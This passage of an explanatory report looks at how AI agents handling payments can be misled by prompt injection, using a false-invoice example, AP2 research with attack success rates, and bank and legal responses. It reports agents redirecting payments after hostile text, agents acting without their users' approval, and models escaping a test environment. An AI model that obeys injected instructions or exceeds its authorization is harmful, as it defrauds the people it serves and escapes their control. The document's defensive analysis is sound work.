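A ten-minute token with the same broad permissions doesn't stop the payment either, because the agent requests the token when the invoice arrives.

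Limiting the token to accounts in the supplier master file helps. Bank A refuses the payment because the new account isn't in the file, so the criminal has to get it added. An agent that can edit the file might add it. If only staff can edit the file, the agent may report that Norwood has changed banks, and a busy clerk may copy the number from the invoice. The next payment to Norwood then goes to the criminal, even though the agent's token is correctly limited.

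With separate read, propose and execute identities, the program that reads the invoice can't pay anyone. The proposal refers to Norwood's record and has no field for an account number, and the treasurer reviews it before any payment. But if the clerk has already changed the account number in that record, the treasurer sees a familiar supplier, a real purchase order and the expected amount, so she approves. The executor checks her signature, the digest, the expiry time and the version of Norwood's record, finds that they all match, and pays the criminal $18,400.

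The executor has worked correctly. Its checks prove that this is the payment she approved, and they give the same result whether or not the proposal is true. Adding a check of the invoice to the executor would not solve the problem, because the executor would then need a language model that reads the hostile text.

The remaining design adds a payee check against a source no agent can write to. For example, the company could keep a separate list of confirmed accounts, and add an account only after an employee has called the supplier on a number from the original contract. Before paying, the executor looks for Norwood's new account on this list, does not find it, and stops.

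| Design | What stops the payment to the new account | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent broad key | Nothing | Any payment, at any time |
| Short-lived broad token | Nothing | Any payment while the agent can get tokens |
| Short-lived token for known payees | Bank A, unless someone has added the account to the master file | False bills from known suppliers |
| Three identities | The proposal format, or the treasurer if she notices that the record has changed | Any false proposal that she approves |
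| Three identities and an independent payee check | The executor | False bills from real suppliers, and accounts that staff confirmed by mistake |

The payee check needs a source that is independent of the invoice. The master file isn't independent in this example, even if no agent can write to it, because a clerk updated it from the invoice. Calling the phone number printed on the invoice fails too, since the criminal would answer. Many European banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer. This gives the company another source, though a criminal may be able to open an account in a similar name.

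A payee check also can't establish that the company owes the money. If Norwood itself bills for boxes it never sent, the bill passes the check because Norwood's account is on the confirmed list. The company can catch that bill by comparing it with a delivery record that warehouse staff enter and the agent can't edit.

### What AP2 signs

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a shopping agent prove cryptographically that its user authorized a purchase. Google released version 0.1 in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. That same month, it contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Three groups of researchers have examined whether proof of authorization also guarantees that the agent's decision was sound.

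The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed authorizations. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds in version 0.2. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the user authorized the purchase, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that the user authorized the payment.

If the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it. A separate display, which does not use a language model, then shows the user the details for approval. Both mandates contain the same digest of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can attach the user's payment to a different cart. The merchant and the payment companies then return receipts. Under the AP2 specification, the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

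A user who will be away signs open mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and can set a maximum amount and list the permitted payees. The agent later signs closed mandates for a particular cart, and the companies that receive them check the cart against the user's limits.

For Norwood's payment, mandates would provide much the same protection as a signed proposal. But nobody signs the product descriptions, tool results and messages that lead the agent to choose a cart, so a dishonest merchant can influence that choice before there is anything to sign.

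### Misleading the agent before anyone signs

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this on version 0.1. They built a shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with hostile text in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first every time, and in six the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. It never happened in ten trials without hostile text. In another ten trials, the user was the attacker and twice obtained another customer's data.

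These results come from one shopping task and one model, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how common they would be. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering external text and having software outside the model check sensitive requests, but they did not test either defense.

Louck and colleagues tested the unmodified sample software for version 0.2.0. In the third round of rewording, their attacks fetched another user's payment details 90% of the time and corrupted the cart 56% of the time, up from 32% and 14% in the first round. A newer model accepted a false factual claim 73.3% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the model used in the other two attacks. The higher rates therefore apply to an attacker who keeps rewording the attack and, for the factual claim, to the more susceptible model.

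The proposed defense, A-VIP, mostly compares records instead of judging text. It ties each request for payment details to the user's own session. It also compares the cart with the products and prices the user saw, and rejects an extra item, a changed price or a different payee. These checks blocked the first two attacks without rejecting legitimate purchases.

The same checks rejected none of the 68 carts in which a false claim had led the agent to a more expensive product, because each cart accurately listed a real product at its displayed price. For these cases, A-VIP asks the user to confirm any choice that costs more than the cheapest suitable product. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products. The user had set no budget in those 16 purchases and had set one in the other 8, so stating a budget avoids the extra question.

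AP2's own limits stopped redirected and inflated payments when someone filled them in, but the sample agent for users who are present leaves them empty. Louck and colleagues applied a list of permitted payees to 634 payments that agents had redirected to an attacker, and the list rejected all of them. A maximum set at the displayed price rejected all 534 inflated payments but accepted all 597 carts with an unrequested item, because their totals had not changed.

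Aviv and colleagues examined AP2 more broadly. They found no complete public deployment, so they built a test system with five arrangements of agents and tools. They identified 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one arrangement. The ratings assume no added defenses and don't measure how often an attack would work.

In one of their demonstrations, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need an authorization of up to $80, and it omits the payee from its price quote. An agent that should warn the user raises no objection because a change to its instructions has made it too lenient. The user approves an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on the payee. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

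The recommended fixes return the decision to the user. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and highlight when any payee is allowed. It should reject a limit above the user's own unless she explicitly authorizes it. Fixed code, rather than a model's instructions, should determine when to warn her.

In all these attacks the signatures worked as designed, but someone had corrupted the decision before the signatures could protect the transaction. The signatures are still useful after an attack. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes that, in a dispute, AP2's records can show what information each party had. A shopper could use them in a complaint against a known merchant. They would help the company less if the criminal had already emptied the false Norwood account.

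### What the treasurer has to see

When the treasurer approved the false proposal, her screen showed Norwood, $18,400 and a real purchase order. It didn't show that someone had changed Norwood's account and nobody had confirmed the new one. An approval screen should show the account number, when it last changed and who confirmed it. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* argues for this approach more generally, because an approved request can have a different effect once the data behind it changes.

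She also has to see the real payment and not the agent's description of it. Coding agents often write the summaries that people approve, so a hijacked agent can describe a harmless action and carry out a different one. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets four conditions for preventing this:

- A trusted program describes the action by examining the action itself.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security.
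- The agent cannot alter the screen or answer for the user.
- The approval works only for the action shown.

Weng built a partial prototype for computer commands. It displayed no warning for 10.0% of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary tools. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect, which would cause too many prompts. A payment is much easier to describe accurately because it has only a few fields with fixed meanings. Weng did not test whether people understand an accurate description.

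*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested language models as approvers. Fifteen models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description of a request and 98% when trusted software displayed the actual request. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. These figures support showing approvers the actual request, though they don't measure how people would respond.

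Even an accurate display can mislead if it shows one action at a time. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hostile text in a vendor's note leads the agent to break that limit, and the agent then asks permission to send the auditor a report. That request looks fine by itself, so the approver needs to see what the earlier steps put in the report. Similarly, the treasurer should see a change to Norwood's account alongside the payment that depends on it.

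### How carefully people check

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic also measured carelessness more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

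If a treasurer caught false proposals at the 13.6% rate, about six out of seven would get through. She may well do better, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to protect, and a payee and an amount are easier to read than a computer command. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a treasurer who has approved fifty genuine invoices in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be false.

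Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people pay more attention when there is more to decide, although they may reject many plans because they want the work done differently. Most products don't take advantage of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 agent systems that request approval during a task and found that most ask about every command or call.

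The company could have another model, instead of the treasurer, check payments, but that model would have the same difficulty with a false account number. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It reported in its earlier post that its checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

### Fewer approvals, a phone call and a delay

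The company can keep the treasurer attentive by asking her to review fewer payments. Fixed rules can approve a payment if the account is on the confirmed list, the amount matches the purchase order, and the warehouse has recorded the delivery. If 190 of 200 invoices in a month pass these tests, she has ten to review, each with a specific reason, such as "account changed on Tuesday". But nobody looks at a false invoice that satisfies every rule. Reviewing a few of the automatic payments each month would help find gaps in the rules.

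When a supplier's account is new or has changed, a member of staff should call the supplier on a number the company had before the request arrived, and ask the supplier to state the new account number. Only that person should be able to add the account to the confirmed list, because an agent that could record the result of the call could also record a call that never took place.

This requires one phone call per change of account, not one per payment, so it takes little time if suppliers rarely change accounts. It fails if the criminal also controls the supplier's phone or works for the supplier. Sending a notice to another contact at the supplier makes the fraud harder, because the criminal would have to deceive or control both people.

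Delaying the first payment to a new account gives the real supplier time to object. The company could hold the money for two business days and notify Norwood at its existing address. Railway adopted a similar delay for deletions after the PocketOS incident. The executor or the bank has to enforce the delay, because an agent could read hostile text and conclude that the payment is urgent.

A delay helps only if someone receives the notice and can stop the payment by objecting. An objection should therefore cancel the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system in which an approval to pay an invoice stops working if the company later blocks the vendor.

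Waiting can also cost money. If Norwood offers 2% off for early payment, a two-day hold might lose the company $368. That is a reasonable price for protecting $18,400 when an account has just changed, but there is little reason to delay every payment to an account that has worked for years.

### Tracking where data came from

The agent legitimately needs to read the invoice and request a payment. The damage occurs when it copies the account number from the invoice into the payment request. Credentials can't prevent this, because a token specifies what the agent may do, not where the agent got its information.

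CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, tracks that information. It builds on the division between a privileged and a quarantined model, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. The privileged model writes a short program. Ordinary code runs the program, labels each value with its source, and checks the labels against a policy before using a tool.

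Suppose the treasurer asks the agent to pay Norwood's October invoice. The policy might allow the amount to come from the invoice if it matches the purchase order, but require the account number to come from the confirmed list. If the account number came from the invoice, its label shows this, and the code blocks the payment. The label stays with the number when the program copies it or combines it with other data. A convincing invoice doesn't change the result, because no model makes the final check.

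Aviv and colleagues recommend the same principle for AP2. In the camera example, the merchant's text could supply a price, but its label would keep it from justifying a higher limit. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies a related rule in which software checks, just before an action runs, that each protected field has authority for that exact action.

Origin tracking doesn't show whether a value is true. If Norwood overstates a freight charge, the label still correctly shows that the charge came from Norwood's invoice. Origin tracking also doesn't help if a clerk types the criminal's account number into the confirmed list, because the number then has a trusted source. Someone also has to decide which sources to trust for each field, and a mistake in that policy will affect every payment.

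Tracking also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Louck and colleagues report that CaMeL's division between models lowers performance by several percentage points. Such designs have particular difficulty when the right next step depends on a document's contents. For example, if a user asks the agent to "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the model that writes the program can't plan those steps without reading the email.

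For accounts payable, the company already gets much of this benefit if its policy service, rather than the agent, fills in the payee and the amount. Full tracking is more valuable for an agent that handles varied requests, where nobody can list the important fields in advance.

### An agent that can only read

A company might let the agent read and advise but never pay. Such an agent can still leak what it reads or mislead the person who does pay.

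Louck and colleagues asked Google's consumer assistant to recommend one of two products. When they pasted a merchant's false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant found similar claims on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. It never recommended that product in 12 trials with a page that lacked the claim. The samples are small, but the difference is large. Such a recommendation could lead to a payment even if the assistant had no permission to buy anything, because its user could act on it.

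In the same way, a read-only agent could tell the treasurer that Norwood has changed banks and that the new account is correct. She might then log in to Bank A and send the $18,400 herself. The payment would not use the agent's credentials, and Bank A's records would correctly show that she made it. The company therefore has to apply the payee check and the delay to payments people enter as well as those agents propose.

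## What access do banks, payment networks and regulators allow agents today?

In autumn 2026 most large US banks let a customer's agent read an account through an approved connection but would not let it pay from the account. Banks' own agents may do more, although banks have been tightening the limits on those too.

### Customers' agents

A customer can connect an AI agent to her bank in two ways. She can give the agent her username and password so that it logs in as her, or she can use an open banking provider, a company that passes account data from banks to other software with the customer's permission. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for its user. Mother Jones reports that Muse connects through one such provider, Plaid. Some users type their bank password into Plaid, while others approve the connection on the bank's own website without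 giving Plaid the password.

Several banks objected to the first method within days of each other. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) covers the week from October 13 to October 20. It counts four outright blocks but lists only three, because Wells Fargo allowed agents at the customer's risk. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) adds Bank of America. The table includes only each company's public statements and terms.

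| Company | Position it has confirmed | What an outside agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Third parties may not log in with a customer's credentials | Read data such as balances through providers such as Plaid |
| Citi | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Read limited data through certain open banking providers |
| Bank of America | It is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable | Read balances through authorized connections, according to PYMNTS |
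| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorized agents, including Muse | Read balances and do research, once Schwab finishes a controlled connection |
| Wells Fargo | Customers may use agents at their own risk | Whatever the customer's login permits, unless the bank restricts it |
| Morgan Stanley | It has not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms" | Not stated |

The table omits Morgan Stanley's reported block on agents because Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, attributes it to unnamed people familiar with the decision. Similar sources told her that agents had contacted call centers and tried to take actions that their users apparently had not requested. Morgan Stanley's denial doesn't contradict the reported block, since a bank can block agents before any of them misbehaves.

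Reuters also relied on two unnamed people when it reported that major banks were blocking outside agents. According to Gulf News, a banking source warned Reuters against calling the agents' activity unauthorized when the account holder had willingly shared her login. Mills similarly said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the agents were mostly following their users' instructions and were not emptying accounts. Her examples of unapproved behavior included an agent that called a bank to complain without asking its user first.

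None of these reports established that a customer had lost money. The number of attempts also appears small. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Banks can count only the agents they recognize, so the true figure could be higher.

Schwab plans to build its read-only connection on the Model Context Protocol. IBTimes UK points out that the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only by itself. Schwab has to enforce that limit through the permissions it grants, just as a company has to restrict each token it gives its own agent.

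### Why banks object to shared passwords

Bank of America has asked customers not to give their passwords to anyone, "including an AI-enabled tool or agent that offers to act on your behalf", according to TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*. Chase gives the same advice. A common objection to sharing passwords, repeated in the National Law Review, is that the bank's systems can't distinguish the agent from the customer.

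The same problem makes a ban hard to enforce. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorized the agent in her account. A bank might recognize software by its network address or the speed of its clicks, but an agent that imitates a person well could pass these checks. Banks can also block legitimate purchases. TechRadar reports that some have locked customers out of their accounts after flagging an agent's purchase as unauthorized.

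Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal to a company when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help a bank apply different rules to agents that identify themselves. Criminals could omit the signal, so the bank would still need to treat unmarked logins with suspicion.

These restrictions mainly concern consumers' logins. The accounts-payable agent belongs to a company, which would normally reach Bank A through a business connection with its own contract. That contract may let software submit payments, as many companies' accounting programs have done for years, but not mention software that chooses the payee. The National Law Review advises banks to consider adding terms about agents to these contracts, called treasury management agreements. The company should therefore ask Bank A in writing whether its agent may propose payments and which credential the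 agent should use.

Some smaller providers allow more, as Meow does with its request-to-spend and fully autonomous access.

### Safety and cheap deposits

The banks say they are protecting customers. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, told investors on October 13 that outside agents were too risky for both clients and the bank. Hostile text still often misleads some models, so a bank has good reason to worry about an agent that holds a full login.

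Banks also have money at stake. The chief economist of the investment company Apollo warned that an agent could move a customer's spare cash from the average US checking account, which pays 0.1% interest, into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5% (The Paypers, 2026, summarizing a Financial Times report). On a balance of $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10.

The bank would lose what the customer gained. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. That is an extreme case, because many customers would never use an agent and customers need some of the cash for bills, but even a tenth of that cost would be about $4.7 billion a year.

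The banks acted soon after Muse appeared and before any report of customer losses, which could be either sensible caution or an early defense of their deposits. The Paypers reports that banks had told regulators about the risk to deposits. Continued read-only access also fits both explanations, since an agent that can only read can't steal money or move savings to a competitor.

What the banks do next will be better evidence of whether safety is their main concern. If it is, they should be willing to accept a payment that an agent proposes and the customer approves on a trusted screen, even when the money is going to a rival's savings account. Bank of America has moved some way toward this. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank was working with AI providers so that a person authorizes money leaving an account. JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, its own tool for sweeping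 idle cash between accounts, and has given no date for giving outside agents access.

AI companies have adopted some of the same limits. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Google's Gemini now offers a read-only tool for analyzing spending, and that Anthropic launched a similar one in November. An agent that uses these tools can still give bad financial advice, but the customer would have to act on it herself.

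### Banks' own agents

Banks have used agents internally for some time. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, by June 2025 BNY had one kind of agent that checked payment instructions and another that found weaknesses in the bank's software, wrote repairs and then asked a human manager to approve them. Neither had broad access to company information.

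During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No bank was affected, but several set up teams to check their own systems for similar weaknesses. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on November 23, describes the changes that followed. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and did not say which bank had adopted which control, so the number of sources behind each claim matters. The table also draws on a longer version of the report in the Hindustan Times.

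| Control | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limit what agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Study how to detect an agent using an employee's credentials, and review "kill switches" that disconnect it | Four |
| Test, strengthen or extend access controls that already existed | Three |
| Restrict agents' credentials and the activities and systems they cover | Two |
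| Bring agents into the bank's existing identity and access programs | Two |
| Keep test environments apart from the systems used in daily banking | Two |
| Limit how long agents can keep working | One |
| Limit how much work an agent can do | One |
| Record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved | One |
| Test backup processes for work such as loan processing and fraud detection | One |

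The claims about which systems an agent can reach are better supported than the claim about a limit on its running time, which comes from one person. That limit is the closest of these controls to a short-lived credential, but it works differently. A bank could stop an agent after an hour but leave its access token valid for a day, and a thief who had the token could keep using it. Neither version of the report gives a lifetime for any credential.

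The interest in employees' credentials suggests that banks take seriously failures like the PocketOS one, in which an agent finds and uses a more powerful credential. A bank can look for signs of this, such as an employee's account making requests at 3 a.m. from a server that runs agents. Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach is more reliable, and one source said banks were doing that with passwords and records.

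Agents can't hide what they did if they can't edit activity records. A bank investigating why $18,400 left an account also needs a record that the agent couldn't have changed.

If an agent has replaced the staff who used to review loans, disconnecting it with a kill switch stops the reviews. The agent may also have started processes that continue without it, so the banks want to be able to identify those too. Shutting down an agent may prevent its next payment, but it doesn't reverse payments already made.

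One source told Reuters the July breach showed that written instructions may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. Banks that reached this conclusion are enforcing limits on their own software outside the model, as they do with customers' agents.

### How European law separates reading from paying

Since 2018, the European Union's second Payment Services Directive has recognized two kinds of outside service that may connect to a customer's payment account: account information services and payment initiation services. An account information service may read the accounts a customer has chosen and may use the data only for that service. A payment initiation service may start a payment the customer has requested, but may not change the amount, the payee or any other feature.

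The firm must register with a national supervisor to read accounts, and needs a fuller authorization to initiate payments. It must also identify itself to the bank as a third party and show which permission it has. In return, the bank can refuse access only if it has objective evidence that the access is unauthorized or fraudulent. A European bank would therefore find it harder than JPMorgan to shut out a licensed company's agent, though it could still reject an unlicensed company's agent that logs in with a customer's password.

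The European regulation that requires dynamic linking also limits how long a service may read a customer's account data before she has to repeat the two-part identity check, generally to 180 days. Between checks, the service may fetch data up to four times a day without her asking, which would cover a balance check every morning. Because the permission lasts so long, it needs the same protection as a refresh token.

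The customer normally has to complete the identity check for each payment, unless an exemption applies. An agent working through a payment initiation service can therefore prepare a payment for a person to confirm. This resembles the division between proposing and executing, with the bank's check as the approval.

The reform of these rules keeps the two services. The European Commission's 2023 proposal would also require banks to provide a dashboard where customers can see which providers have access and withdraw it. A customer who has forgotten which agents she connected could then revoke their access more easily. Parliament has not yet held its final vote, and the existing permissions will probably remain in force until at least late 2028.

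The United States has no settled equivalent. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that required banks to share account data, free of charge, with services their customers had authorized. According to the National Law Review, bank trade groups sued the same day and a federal court blocked enforcement. The first compliance date, April 1, 2026, passed without effect.

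In August 2026 the CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. The open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a consumer's authorized representative. The definition of a representative could decide whether an agent's maker can demand a connection. Even if the maker qualifies, the agent might not be able to make payments, because the 2024 rule concerned data and did not create a payment initiation service like Europe's.

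For now, US banks' own policies mostly determine whether agents can only read account data or also make payments. Banks can tighten or loosen those policies faster than Europe can change its law.

### Agent tokens on card networks

Card companies have been more willing to let agents pay, provided that the agent doesn't hold the card number. They already replace card numbers with tokens when people pay with their phones. These tokens are substitute numbers that work only under certain conditions, so a shop that leaks one exposes less than if it leaked the card number.

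Visa and Mastercard announced versions for agents in April 2025. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, followed that September. The limits below are the ones they described at launch.

| Product | What the agent uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | A token in place of the card number, for an agent the cardholder has chosen | Spending limits and conditions that the cardholder sets |
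| Mastercard Agent Pay | An "Agentic Token", for an agent that Mastercard has registered and verified | What the cardholder has authorized the agent to buy |
| Stripe shared payment token | A token that lets a seller charge the customer without seeing her card details | One seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time |

Stripe's token comes closest to a credential for a single invoice. If Norwood accepted these tokens, the company could issue one that only Norwood could charge, that had a limit of $18,400, and that expired the next day. Someone who copied the token from the agent's log could not spend it at another seller. A criminal would instead need to persuade the company to issue a token for the criminal's own business.

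Visa's and Mastercard's descriptions are less precise. A condition such as "office supplies under $500" protects the cardholder only if someone can check it, and a payment network normally receives the merchant and the total, not every item in the cart. AP2's signed checkout is meant to address this by tying the payment to a particular cart.

A supplier that sends an $18,400 invoice may prefer a bank transfer to a card payment, because a 2.5% card fee would cost it $460. The buyer can dispute a card charge but usually has no comparable right after a wire transfer is completed, so a narrow credential is more valuable for the wire.

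### What official bodies ask for

NIST's project on agent identity is the official work dealing most directly with agents' credentials. It is still gathering comments on questions such as how to apply least privilege to agents. Even NIST's finished guides are voluntary for private companies, though a bank's contract or a supervisor can give them more force by referring to them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, but this advice is not legally binding on companies either. A company that ignores it might still find that choice hard to defend after a loss.

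Binding rules tend to be older and more general. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to limit access to what is needed for legitimate, approved work. The detailed rules under it call for least privilege and separation of duties. The act is not specific to AI agents, but it covers the systems that a bank's agent uses. A European bank that gave an internal agent permanent access to every system would struggle to show that it complied. The act does not regulate how a packaging buyer sets up its own accounts-payable agent, unless the buyer is a financial firm.

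In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. Banks there remain responsible for treating customers fairly and for controlling their own systems, whether a person or an agent does the work. This approach avoids rules that quickly become outdated, but it leaves each bank to decide what makes an agent's credential safe.

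In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed more specific guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions, which expressly cover agents. The authority's guidelines are not law, and failing to follow them is not an offense, but it can consider such a failure when it assesses a firm's risk. Banks therefore have more reason to follow these guidelines than NIST's guides.

US supervisors have said little in public about customers' AI agents. The Paypers reports that bank executives contacted the Federal Reserve about their growing use, and that the Fed declined to comment. Privately, regulators thought the law might need clarifying on how a customer authorizes software to make payments on her behalf. They also welcomed the banks' restrictions, but private approval doesn't create a rule, and a bank can't rely on it in court.

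David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, has argued publicly that banks should support agents that customers have authorized, according to CBS News. He suggested read-only permission for banks that want limits, and called full access with a customer's credentials "a different risk category". His comments match what most of the large banks now do, but they aren't binding on any bank.

### Who pays when an authorized agent is wrong

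Banks have used their contracts to make customers responsible for agents' transactions. Under new terms that took effect on November 24, Wells Fargo treats every transaction an agent starts as authorized by the customer and accepts no duty to monitor the agent, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, says that customers are liable even when an agent exceeds its instructions.

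JPMorgan's new agreement, effective January 1, 2027, similarly treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Citi's terms go further. Realtid reports that these terms leave the customer with the loss even if an AI tool leaks her login details or is hacked, though they do not cover Citi's own agents. PNC and Citizens have made similar changes. WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts* (2026) dates PNC's change to December 19.

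Wells Fargo also expects a customer who withdraws an agent's permission to keep proof and produce it on request. She remains responsible until she notifies the bank. The bank argues that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't see them. This is a fair point, but many customers won't know what counts as proof. A consultant quoted in the article asks what happens if a customer can show that she told her agent to stop, but it carried on.

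Revoking an agent's access is harder when the customer has given it a password. Telling the agent to stop doesn't delete the password from wherever the agent's maker stored it, so the customer also has to change the password. If each agent had its own token, the bank could cancel one agent's access itself and keep the record. The National Law Review advises banks to provide a working way to revoke access for this reason.

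In the United States, Regulation E limits what a consumer can lose through unauthorized electronic transfers, and federal law prohibits a bank from using a contract to waive that protection. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if it is made by a person to whom the consumer gave her login, even if that person exceeds her instructions. This exception no longer applies once she tells the bank that the person doesn't have permission anymore.

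It is unclear how this applies to an agent, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. A court might decide that the customer gave her login to the company that runs the agent. If so, she would probably bear the loss when Muse misinterprets her instructions and pays the wrong bill.

Whether a transfer counts as unauthorized is harder to predict after a prompt injection. Suppose a criminal hides instructions in a web page that cause a customer's agent to send him $500. If he had tricked the customer into revealing her password and then made the transfer himself, the law would treat it as unauthorized. Here, he never had her password. The bank could say that the transfer came from an agent she had chosen, and she could say that a thief had started it. Both descriptions are accurate, and Regulation E was written before this question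 arose.

Under European law, a bank's duty to refund a payment depends first on whether the payer consented to it. If she did not, her bank generally has to refund her quickly, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. To refuse a refund, the bank has to show more than that someone used her credentials. If a payment initiation service is at fault, the bank refunds her first and recovers the money from that service. A customer who used a licensed service therefore has a clearer claim than one who gave an unlicensed agent her password. If a customer personally confirmed a payment after an agent misled her, though, the bank can argue that she consented.

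A company has less protection than a consumer. Regulation E covers only consumers, and European law lets banks and businesses agree to drop several of its rules. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, governs most business transfers. If Bank A and the company have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company usually bears the loss, even if nobody there approved the payment.

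The company is in an even worse position with the false Norwood invoice, because the treasurer did approve the payment. The order named Norwood but gave the criminal's account number. Under Article 4A, the bank that receives the money can generally rely on the number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number belong to different parties. The company could try to recover the $18,400 from the criminal, but the money may already have left the account.

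The company could also try to recover the money from whoever supplied the agent. That depends on the contract, and proving fault would be difficult if the supplier had warned that the model could follow hostile instructions and the company had given the agent a broad credential anyway. Before connecting the agent to Bank A, the company should settle terms that cover at least a leaked credential, a manipulated agent and an ordinary mistake, since a supplier that accepts responsibility for a leak may refuse it for the other two.
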